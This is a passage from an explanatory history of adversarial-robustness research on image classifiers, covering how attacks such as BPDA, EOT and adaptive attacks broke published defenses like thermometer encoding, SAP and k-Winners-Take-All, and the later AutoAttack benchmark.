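For x = 0.66 it gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Each of the six positive numbers rises one for one with x, so each has a slope of 1. The attacker feeds the real digits, 1111110000, through the network and finds how the loss L would respond to a change in each digit. Passing those ten slopes back through τ̂ leaves the sum of the first six:

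∂L/∂x ≈ ∂L/∂τ₁ + ∂L/∂τ₂ + … + ∂L/∂τ₆

If the sum is positive, the attacker brightens the pixel, and if it is negative, the attacker darkens it.

The published paper relates the two functions by τ = floor(τ̂), which is a slip. Rounding 0.56 or 0.06 down gives 0, so all ten digits would be 0. Rounding up gives the correct encoding, 1111110000, so the equation needs a ceiling instead. The slip doesn't affect the attack, which never rounds τ̂ because it uses the real encoding on the forward pass and only the slope of τ̂ on the backward pass.

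The designers knew that ordinary gradient descent did not work on the encoding's digits, so they built their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent. A network with thermometer encoding kept 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against this attack at a budget of 0.031, about eight brightness levels. BPDA reduced the accuracy of the same kind of network to 1 percent at half that budget and to zero at the full budget, no better than a network without the encoding.

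*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) made a larger claim for combining the encoding with adversarial training, reporting that this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00 to 79.16 percent. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the result with the designers' attack, measuring about 80 percent, but accuracy fell to 30 percent when they used BPDA. A model with adversarial training alone scored 47 percent under their attacks, so adding the encoding had made the model considerably weaker. They attributed this to the training, which had taught the network to resist the designers' weak attack but had not prepared it for a stronger one.

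### Averaging over random draws

Cihang Xie's group defended ImageNet classifiers, which sort photographs into a thousand classes, by resizing and shifting each image at random. The defense takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels, scales it to a random size of up to 330, and places it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331, with zeros filling the rest. A change that an attacker tunes to one size and position may fail at another. Xie, Zhang and colleagues combined the method with a form of adversarial training and ranked second in a 2017 defense competition, according to their notes on the entry, *NIPS2017 adv challenge defense*.

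Xie's group had also tried to break it by searching for changes that worked across a small fixed set of sizes and positions. That left one classifier correct on 32.8 percent of the images it had originally classified correctly. The group dismissed an attack over a much larger set as "computationally impossible". There are 12,528 combinations of size and position, and running the network on all of them at every step of an attack would indeed be slow.

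An attacker doesn't have to run them all. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, a technique Athalye had helped develop the year before, makes the *average* output the target of the attack. If t is a random transformation from a distribution T, then

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, which a modest number of random samples estimates well. At each step the attacker draws a few new sizes and positions, averages the gradients, and changes the image accordingly. Because the draws are new each time, the search cannot end with a change that works for only a fixed few, as the group's own attack had. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten trials, and they produced their chosen wrong class every time.

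Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), by Guneet Dhillon's group, puts the randomness inside the network by switching off some neurons at each layer, mostly those with weak activity, and scaling up the rest to compensate. According to Athalye and colleagues, the designers had tested it only with one-step attacks, which follow the gradient of one random draw. They reported that averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9 percent at a budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. Carlini later had to correct this result.

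Chuan Guo's group proposed five ways to alter an image before classifying it. The attackers used EOT alone against random cropping and rescaling, and BPDA alone against JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colors. The two strongest methods combined randomness with jumps, so the attackers used EOT and BPDA together. One of these methods drops random pixels and fills the gaps with a smooth reconstruction. The other, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Guo's group had measured over 60 percent accuracy for their best versions and attributed this to the attacker not knowing the random draws. The attackers didn't need to know the draws because they averaged over them, and they reduced accuracy to zero.

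### Defenses with a long computation inside

Two of the nine defenses were designed to replace a possibly adversarial image with a nearby natural-looking one. PixelDefend, by Yang Song's group, uses a network that estimates how probable an image is. It adjusts the input's pixels within a small limit to make the image more probable, then classifies the result. Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei's group, uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture resembling the training data. To classify an image x, it runs many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points to find a z that makes G(z) as close as possible to x, then classifies G(z).

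An attacker who differentiates through every step of such a search runs into the vanishing and exploding products described above. Song's group had dismissed attacks on the complete system for this reason and because of the computation required. BPDA avoids differentiating through the search. PixelDefend's output resembles its input, so the attackers ran it on the forward pass and treated it as doing nothing on the backward pass. The attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier behind PixelDefend to 9 percent, compared with the 46 percent Song's group had claimed. The attackers used a later version of the probability network because a trained copy was available, so the system they attacked was not quite the same. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

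For defenses of this kind Athalye and colleagues also proposed reparameterization. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the defense leaves its outputs alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The defended classifier's output is then f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)). This no longer includes the long computation g, so the attacker can search over z with an ordinary gradient. For Defense-GAN, the natural choice of h is the generator itself. If the generator made a picture, a perfect search for the closest picture it can make would return the original unchanged.

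Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, taking less than a minute for each. This refuted Defense-GAN's premise that adversarial images lie outside what the generator can produce. It did not break the defense itself, because Defense-GAN's imperfect search returned a slightly different picture, and that difference was enough to undo the attack. The researchers then used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45 percent of images. So reparameterization, as the paper used it, broke none of the seven defenses.

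### The nine results

The table gives each defense's accuracy in its designers' tests and under the new attacks. Most of the designers' figures come from Athalye and colleagues' account of the papers. Those for SAP and adversarial training come from robust-ml, a public list of defenses, their claims and later analyses. The L2 budgets are averages per pixel, so they look much smaller than the L2 lengths quoted earlier.

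| Defense | Dataset and budget | Designers' test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (Buckman) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (Guo) | ImageNet, L2 0.005 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 51% at 0.016 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | a detector, no accuracy claim | 5% |
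| PixelDefend (Song) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training (Na) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Defense-GAN (Samangouei) | MNIST, L2 0.005 | 96% | 55% |

Several designers recommended combining their method with adversarial training, but the figures here are for the method alone. SAP's 0 percent accuracy slightly overstates the break, because it was measured at about twice the perturbation budget in the designers' claim. The fairer comparison is at 0.015, where accuracy was 9 percent rather than the claimed 51 percent, which refutes the claim almost as thoroughly.

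Defense-GAN's 55 percent is the highest score in the table, but it was measured on MNIST digits, which are far easier to defend than CIFAR-10 photographs, and its designers had claimed 96 percent. The accuracy reported for cascade adversarial training held up because Na's group had measured it properly. They had trained one network on adversarial examples made against another, then tested the result with the Carlini–Wagner attack, the strongest available. They reported 16 percent, which Athalye and colleagues could not meaningfully lower. Mądry's method scores over 70 percent at the same budget.

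### Warning signs

A designer who knows nothing about BPDA can still notice that a gradient is failing. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should not occur if an attack is working:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack can do everything the one-step attack can, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
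- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image altogether.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries within the budget, finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not lead to a much higher success rate.

Some of these signs appeared in the designers' own results. Buckman's group transferred adversarial examples from an ordinary adversarially trained model to the thermometer model, whose accuracy fell to 67 percent. Their white-box attack only reduced it to 80 percent. The attack with less access was more effective, so 80 percent could not be the model's true white-box accuracy. Samangouei's group attacked Defense-GAN using the Carlini–Wagner method with no limit on the distortion, and even the most vulnerable version withstood the attack on some images.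 The designers appear to have taken such results as evidence of robustness.

A defense that shows none of these signs may still be masking its gradients. In an earlier version of the paper, Athalye and colleagues wrote that every masking defense they knew of showed at least one of the signs. The published version keeps only the caution that the signs may not cover every case. In a second ICML talk, they recommended running attacks for more than 100 iterations and perhaps more than 1,000, plotting accuracy against the size of the change to the input, and trying attacks that use no gradient. They also warned against training a defense on some known attacks and testing it on others that were held back, a habit from ordinary machine learning. Such a test is not an adaptive attack, because nobody designed the held-back attacks with the defense in mind.

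### Why adversarial training stood

Mądry's group had trained their network to keep the loss low under the most damaging change δ within the budget. Nobody can find that change exactly, so they approximated it with PGD. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the current network to get an altered copy x + δ of each image x. It then computes the slope of the loss on those copies with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. If δ really is the worst change, this slope equals the slope of the worst-case loss, so training on the altered copies lowers the worst case. If the attack is weak, this justification fails and the network learns to resist changes that a better attacker would not choose, as happened with the adversarially trained thermometer model.

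The result is an ordinary network with unusual weights. It has no rounding step, no random draws and no long search before classification, so an attacker can compute its gradient without a special technique. Athalye and colleagues noted that Mądry's group had checked for all the behaviors on their list. Their attacks left the model with 47 percent accuracy, about what Mądry's group had reported. In their first ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues said they had not been able to break the model at all and challenged the audience to try.

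This evidence comes from attacks that failed, so the 47 percent remains an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. It is better evidence than most defenses had, because the same researchers had just succeeded against seven other defenses. Over the following years, other researchers' attacks lowered the figure only slightly, and improved versions of the same training slowly raised it.

The claim was also modest. The model misclassifies more than half of the attacked images, and it gets about 87 percent of unaltered ones right, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary network that Athalye and colleagues trained. They also cautioned that researchers had found adversarial training hard to carry out on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training against L∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured by other distances.

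### How the defenders replied

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the designers, and in the paper they thank members of five of the seven groups for discussing their defenses. Two of the groups disagreed with Athalye and colleagues about what the groups had originally claimed.

Guo's group replied that their defense might be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process. That may well be true, but such an attacker is weaker than the white-box attacker against whom they had reported results. Relying on secrecy is also hard to reconcile with Kerckhoffs' principle unless the secret part is easy to replace. The database of clean patches might qualify, since a defender could swap it, but an attacker might build a similar one, as Carlini and Wagner had built auto-encoders similar to MagNet's.

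Xingjun Ma's group replied that their method was not intended as a defense. They had studied local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how an input's distances to its neighbors are distributed, found that it was higher for adversarial examples from existing attacks than for normal images, and trained a detector on it. The reply is partly fair, and Athalye and colleagues accepted it in the paper. Still, Ma's group had argued that the detector was hard to evade, citing an adaptive attack that failed. The attack penalized images with a high LID score, but that score depends on which neighbors are nearest. These change as the image moves, while the gradient only points away from the current ones.

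Instead of repairing that attack, Athalye and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the classifier alone and set it to produce high-confidence examples, in which the wrong class leads by a wide margin. The detector classified most of them as normal. It had learned to recognize adversarial examples that barely cross into the wrong class, much as several of the 2017 detectors had learned features specific to particular attacks.

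The acknowledgements name nobody from the groups behind SAP and Defense-GAN, the two defenses whose results researchers later had to revise.

In their ICML slides, Athalye and colleagues said they had first reproduced each defense's original claim using the weak attack behind it. They acknowledged that they might have made mistakes, but noted that their code was public. Only four of the nine defenses had complete code available when they wrote the paper, so they rebuilt the other five and got one of them wrong.

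Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain the error. SAP makes r random draws at each layer, and each draw picks neuron j with a probability pⱼ proportional to the size of its activity. The chance that the neuron survives is

qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

The designers set r to the number of neurons in the layer and averaged the network's output over many runs. Carlini, who wrote the new version and took sole responsibility for the mistake, left out the averaging. Without it, accuracy on unaltered images was too low, and he had to double r to reach the 83 percent that the designers had reported. Doubling r made SAP switch off fewer neurons, so the attackers had broken a milder defense than the one Dhillon's group had published. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, one with average activity has pⱼ = 0.001, and SAP switches it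 off about 37 percent of the time with r = 1,000 but only 14 percent with r = 2,000.

The 2018 attack failed against the correct version of SAP. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it reached its target class on fewer than half the images, and SAP's accuracy stayed where its designers had claimed. Dhillon and Carlini then went through the warning signs. They made adversarial examples on the same network without SAP and tried them on the network with SAP, where 70 percent reached their target. An attack that ignored the defense did better than one that accounted for it, so the problem was the gradient. They switched to BPDA, keeping the random pruning on the forward pass and leaving it out of the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1 percent.

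So the 2018 conclusion about SAP was correct, but the published evidence for it was wrong for two years. Dhillon and Carlini say they could find the mistake only because both groups had released their code. They also caution that BPDA often weakens an attack, because it follows a gradient known to be wrong, and that it happened to help here.

The gap in the Defense-GAN result closed earlier. In a 2019 revision of their paper, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, took up the challenge that Carlini had set in the ICML talk. They searched among the generator's own pictures, as the 2018 reparameterized attack had, but added random noise to each picture and averaged over it:

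maximize over z: E[ L( C(G(z) + noise), y ) ], subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

C is the classifier and y is the digit's true label. The earlier attack had failed because Defense-GAN's imperfect search introduces small shifts in the picture. A picture that fools the classifier despite the noise is likely to fool it despite those shifts too. Accuracy fell from 55 to 3 percent with the settings Athalye and colleagues used, and to 5 percent with those the designers recommended.

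However, the limit in that formula allows large changes. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a limit of 0.0051 per pixel allows a total L2 change of about 4.0, and Goodfellow had found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart. Because the attack could make changes this large and searched among images that all resemble real digits, it may sometimes have produced a different digit that the classifier then labeled correctly. Such cases could account for some of the fall to 3 percent, so the figure is weaker evidence of how well Defense-GAN would resist changes too small to alter the digit.

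## 2019–2020: thirteen defenses that had tested themselves

### The 2019 guidelines

By early 2019 so many defenses had failed that people who built them and people who broke them wrote a joint guide to testing them, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The nine researchers, from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, included Carlini, Athalye and Mądry, as well as Papernot, who had helped design defensive distillation, and Goodfellow, who had helped design thermometer encoding. The group cited 17 papers that had exposed faulty evaluations, and estimated that only one paper re-tested old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

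Designers often ran well-known attacks at their default settings and took the failures as evidence of robustness. But researchers had tuned those settings against older defenses, so an attack could fail on a new defense only because nobody had adjusted it. Carlini and colleagues asked designers to state a threat model precise enough for someone to prove the claim wrong, and then to try as hard as they could to break their own defense. They also asked for the code and trained weights. In the 2018 study, the attackers had spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them.

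Much of the guide lists checks on the attack, including the warning signs from 2018 and others. If doubling the number of steps makes the attack succeed more often, the designer stopped the attack too early. Against a randomized defense, the designer should first fix the random draws and confirm that the attack works, then let them vary again. Designers who invent a new attack should try it on a deliberately weakened model.

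The guide also recommends attacks that use no gradient. In a score-based attack, the attacker changes the image slightly, measures how the class scores change, and estimates a slope from the differences. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. Both are slow, sometimes needing more than 100,000 queries, and are mainly used to reveal masked gradients.

Carlini and Wagner also used the guide to correct a misreading of their 2017 paper. They had included the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it. They regretted not making this clear and asked others not to cite the paper as a reason to test against such an attacker.

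Carlini and colleagues warned that the checklist's items were "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could pass every check, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses then known, failed at least one. The researchers thought following the list without considering the particular defense would probably do harm.

### How the thirteen were chosen

Within a year most designers had accepted that they needed to test their defenses with an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defenses tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented every one. By their own account, three of the thirteen had no adaptive evaluation, so "nearly all" is a little generous. Access to code was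 no longer the obstacle it had been, because every group had published its code or supplied it on request.

They chose only defenses that one of the three conferences had accepted, which meant that independent reviewers had found them sound, and each defense had to illustrate a distinct idea. If two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they chose only one of them. They reported every defense they had initially selected, including any that proved hard to break.

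Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the thirteen defenses at random, so their result gives no failure rate for the field. In a random sample, thirteen failures would have been strong evidence that at least about four in five such defenses fail. One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the study mainly tested defenses not based on adversarial training, the approach with the best record. It does show that, across very different designs, a robustness claim was unreliable even when a leading conference had accepted the paper and the designers had tried an adaptive attack.

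The table gives the results Tramèr and colleagues report. Unless marked otherwise, the figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defense | How it works | Earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Adds noise and checks how the class scores move | 71% detected | 0% detected |
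| Generative classifier | Scores how well each class accounts for the image | Accuracy above zero even at 25/255 | Always fooled |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses MNIST digits to remove changes to a few pixels | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Fooled by a median of 14.8 pixels |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network to map each class near a fixed point | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Many two-way classifiers each supply one bit of a code | 57% | Under 5% |
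| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ about the wrong classes | 48% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| EMPIR | Three networks with different numerical precision vote | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency | Compares transcripts of part of a recording and the whole | Unlimited attacks sometimes failed | Always evaded |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others and averages the scores | About 57% | 43.9% |
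| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one robust detector per class | 30% | 11% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Checks the response to noise and to a trial attack | Designers' attacks mostly failed | 0%, none detected |

The Mixup, ME-Net and asymmetrical-training defenses retained some robustness. Mixup's came from the underlying network, which scored 42.5 percent without the defense.

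### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, drew an unusual conclusion from the 2018 breaks. Attackers had succeeded by approximating gradients that a defense had hidden, so the three set out to build a network with no useful gradient to approximate. Most networks set the negative outputs of each layer to zero. Theirs keeps the k largest outputs, typically a tenth of the layer, and sets the rest to zero:

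φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a layer produces 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and k is 2. It passes on 3.00, 2.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third number to 2.02, the layer passes on 3.00, 0, 2.02 and 0. If the next layer adds the first two numbers and subtracts the third, its result drops from 5.01 to 0.98. Many layers do this in turn, so the network's output jumps constantly as the image changes. Training still works, because a small change to the weights makes the output jump for only a few of the training images, and the loss averages over all of them.

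Xiao and colleagues expected BPDA, the 2018 technique of replacing a broken layer with a smooth function, to fail here. They knew of no smooth function close enough to the new layers, and thought any errors would build up from layer to layer. In their tests, a normally trained network with the new layers kept 13.1 percent accuracy under attack, compared with zero for an ordinary network. With adversarial training it kept 50.7 percent (the attackers quote 50.0), compared with 43.6 percent for adversarial training alone. They also checked for one of the warning signs from 2018 and did not find it, since adversarial examples transferred from other models worked less well than direct attacks.

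Tramèr and colleagues thought the transfer test was too weak. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so their failure is poor evidence for a claim of about 50 percent accuracy under attack. They ran PGD for 400 steps, where the designers had used 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated without rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by accident. They then plotted the class scores along a random direction, over changes of no more than 0.1 percent. The curve was a series of short plateaus with jumps between them. The gradient gives only the slope of the plateau the image is on, so it doesn't reflect the jumps, which account for most of the change in the class scores.

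An attacker can get around this by measuring the slope over a longer distance. Suppose that in some direction the plateaus are flat and 0.001 wide, and each is on average 0.01 higher than the last. The gradient is zero on every plateau. But from 0.03 on one side of the image to 0.03 on the other, the loss makes about 60 jumps and rises by about 0.6. The attacker can follow the resulting slope of about 10.

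The final attack did this in all directions at once. At each step, the attackers drew 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, in pairs on opposite sides of the image, and estimated the average slope. A standard estimate of this kind is

g ≈ 1/(σ²M) · Σ [ L(x + δ) − L(x − δ) ] · δ

where M is 20,000, σ is the standard deviation and the sum runs over the 10,000 pairs. If the loss is higher at x + δ than at x − δ, the estimate moves toward δ. The attackers ran 100 such steps, or two million runs of the network per image. Accuracy fell to zero for the normally trained network and to 0.16 percent for the adversarially trained one.

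The paper's formula averages the gradients at the shifted points, but its text describes an estimate based on differences in the loss. The method in the text explains the result better, because averaging the slopes on the plateaus would still miss the jumps.

The attackers did not need a smooth replacement for the new layer, so the designers' argument about BPDA was irrelevant. The layer had also undone the adversarial training, which would have preserved more than 40 percent accuracy on an ordinary network.

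### The Odds are Odd

A detector can also fail because the designers' own adaptive attack is looking for the wrong kind of image. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, noticed that if an attack has turned a truck into a "dog", adding random noise tends to push the scores partway back toward "truck". Natural images show much less of this drift. Let y be the class the model outputs, z(x)ᵢ the logit for class i, and δ the noise. Leaving out a rescaling step, the detector computes this for every other class i:

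E[ z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)ᵧ ] + [ z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ ]

The second bracket is the winner's lead over class i without noise. The first is the negative of its average lead with noise. Their sum is therefore how much the noise reduces the lead on average, and the detector flags the image if this reduction is too large for any class i.

Suppose the limit is 2. In a natural photograph of a dog, "dog" might lead "truck" by 10 without noise and by 9.5 with it, a loss of 0.5, so the image passes. PGD pushes the wrong class as far ahead as it can, so in an altered photograph of a truck, "dog" might lead by 40 without noise and by 25 with it, a loss of 15. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes the smallest change it can find, so "dog" might lead by only 0.1 without noise and trail by 3 with it, a loss of 3.1. Both losses exceed the limit, so the detector catches both images.

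Roth and colleagues reported detecting 99 percent of PGD examples with under 1 percent false alarms. They also tested the detector against an attacker who knew about it and averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step (the EOT technique from 2018). Detection fell only to 71.4 percent, with 4.5 percent false alarms. They compared this favorably with the best of the ten detectors from 2017, whose detection rate Carlini and Wagner had reduced to 2 percent.

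Tramèr and colleagues traced this attack's failure to its loss function. Averaging helps the wrong class keep its lead under noise, but PGD still maximizes that lead. If the wrong class, "dog", leads by 60 without noise and by 50 with it, "dog" is still far ahead, but the detector measures a drop of 10. To evade the detector, an adversarial image must be classified with moderate confidence, as a natural image is.

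So the attackers took a natural image of another class, xₜ, recorded its logits, and searched for a small change that would give the truck the same ones:

minimize ‖ z(x′) − z(xₜ) ‖²

This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17 percent of the images. A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise and needs more computation caught 10 percent. The attackers then averaged the new loss over noisy copies, and detection fell to zero, below the rate at which the detector flags natural images. The designers had used the same averaging, but on a loss that worked against it.

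Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found nearly the same attack. They matched the average logits of a class, with and without noise, instead of those of a single image. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the detector caught at most 2.2 percent of their examples. They then tried to repair the defense by training a new detector on the logits of these examples. It caught 62.7 percent at first, but only 1.7 percent once they attacked it directly. A detector trained through repeated rounds of attack and retraining caught 2.9 percent. This suggests that the defense failed because it relied on logits, and that a better statistical test would not have fixed it.

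Tramèr and colleagues thought their attack would probably fail if the detector were used with an adversarially trained classifier, because earlier work had found it hard to match logits in this way on such classifiers.

### An attack that stopped too soon

For the ensemble-diversity defense, Tianyu Pang's group trained several networks together and rewarded them for spreading probability differently over the wrong classes. They hoped that a change that fooled one network would not fool the others. The defense had no broken gradient or complicated detector. The group reported 48.4 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels.

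Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because, at a budget of 0.02, the defense seemed to beat a leading adversarially trained model, by 30.4 to 27.8 percent, and the designers had not remarked on it. The designers had used a long list of attacks, but three were close variants of PGD, and each of those had run for only ten steps. Starting from the designers' own code and weights, the attackers made the following changes:

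| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

The other attack starts from a badly distorted image that the model already gets wrong and works back toward the original, staying on the border between right and wrong answers. PGD caused most of the drop in accuracy, though, and it only had to run longer with a larger step size. Doubling the number of steps, as the 2019 guide recommends, would have exposed the problem.

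### Simple attacks

Tramèr and colleagues drew six recurring lessons from the thirteen cases, along with an overarching one, to keep the attack simple. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own adaptive attacks. The team started with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and added to it only when that failed, because there are fewer possible causes to check when a simple attack fails.

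The clearest contrast is with *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, by Shengyuan Hu's group, which proposes a detector with two tests. It rejects an image if random noise changes the model's output too much, which suggests that the image is close to another class. It also rejects an image if a trial attack needs too many steps to change the answer, which suggests that the image is too far from any other class. Hu's group attacked the detector with a sum of four losses, two of which had no usable gradient. The losses conflicted with one another, and when the attack failed, it was hard to tell which loss had caused the failure.

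Tramèr and colleagues first made an ordinary adversarial example x′ with high confidence. They then looked along the straight line between it and the original image x:

x_α = α·x′ + (1 − α)·x

Near x′ the image is too far from other classes, and near the border with the true class it is too sensitive to noise. A binary search found a point between the two that passed both tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero, and the detector detected none of the adversarial images.

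Complicated defenses often had one part that mattered. The generative classifier used three networks and added four terms to get each class's score, but only one term varied much between classes, so the attackers targeted that one. The MNIST version also misclassified unaltered images 5 to 10 percent of the time because of its internal randomness, so anyone could beat it by submitting the same picture until it made a mistake.

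The error-correcting defense computed its final scores in a numerically unstable way that ruined the gradient. Its designers had reported nearly 40 percent accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image gray. They had cited the graph showing this result as evidence that the defense did not mask gradients.

As with thermometer encoding, training against a weak attack did harm. ME-Net combined with adversarial training kept 32 percent accuracy under the new attack, while the same type of network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40 percent.

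### A loss that tracks success

Earlier evaluations had often failed because the loss was hard to optimize. Tramèr and colleagues found that, for several of the thirteen defenses, even finding the highest possible loss might not have produced a successful attack. They call a loss *consistent* if a higher value always means a stronger attack.

Asymmetrical adversarial training shows the difference well, because they thought its designers had done nearly everything right and at first expected it to survive. In one version, a classifier f names a class, and a separate detector for that class then accepts or rejects the image. The designers trained each detector adversarially. Once their attack had fooled the classifier, it tried to maximize

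max over i ≠ y of hᵢ(x′)

where y is the true class and hᵢ is the score from the detector for class i. Suppose the classifier now labels a truck "dog". Only the dog detector's opinion matters. But if the cat detector has the highest score, this loss rewards the attacker for raising it further, and the attacker may use up the budget making the truck look like a cat to a detector that nobody will consult.

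The new attack chose a wrong class t, changed the image until the classifier output t, and then raised hₜ alone. It repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, accuracy fell from 30 to 11 percent. In a second version of the defense, which takes its answer directly from the detectors, accuracy fell from 55 to 37 percent. Doubling the steps and making ten attempts per image lowered the figures by only another point. The attackers thought they were close to the true values, but had no proof.

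Using a consistent loss is still only a guideline, and an attack can succeed without one. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two, and a loss based on the average of all three networks' probabilities is not consistent. Tramèr and colleagues knew this but tried averaging first because it was easy, and the attack reduced accuracy to 1.5 percent.

### Old tools, and the designers' response

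None of the thirteen breaks required a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues blamed the way designers had tested their defenses. Many had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues also put part of the blame on earlier attack papers, including their own, which had presented the successful attack and left out the guesses and failures that led to it. This time they described their first impressions of each defense, the attacks that failed and why they changed course, and they added exercises for the reader.

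NeurIPS reviewers were at first divided over the paper by Tramèr and colleagues. One counted its lack of new techniques as a weakness. Another, who had published widely in security, thought it was important because it showed how poor the accepted defense papers were. The conference accepted the paper after discussion, according to the meta-review.

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of all thirteen defenses and offered them code or adversarial examples to check. Twelve groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply. In 2018, two groups of designers had disagreed with the attackers about what the designers had originally claimed. The attackers now mostly had the designers' own code and models, which probably helped by leaving less room for an error like the one in the 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning.

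### Whether a program could do it

Tramèr and colleagues also claimed that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy had worked on all thirteen defenses. They cited AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning, which its developers had run on four of the same defenses. It had only partly succeeded against two of the four, both of which the hand-designed attacks broke completely, and it could not run on many of the other defenses, such as the detectors.

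One of the NeurIPS reviewers reasonably asked how many of the thirteen defenses needed a hand-made attack, since several had fallen to PGD with better settings. Breaking the ensemble-diversity defense took little more than patient tuning, which a program can do. "The Odds are Odd" is a better example of a defense that needed a hand-made attack, because someone had to work out why the existing loss produced the wrong kind of image.

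They also offered an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem": for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. This is a good reason not to trust a fixed test, since designers can pass it by accident, as many had. It does not rule out a program that analyzes each new defense and designs an attack for it, as the researchers had been doing by hand.

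## 2020–2026: standard tests, slow progress and machines that do the breaking

### AutoAttack

Designers often overestimated a defense because they ran PGD with a poor step size or loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated both choices. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. It uses the same settings for every model, so designers don't have to tune it.

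Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size as they run. The first step is twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole permitted range. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising. It then resumes from the best image found so far. This lets the attack explore with long steps before refining the result with shorter ones. It stops after 100 steps.

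One version uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network's logits are very large, as it did with defensive distillation. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

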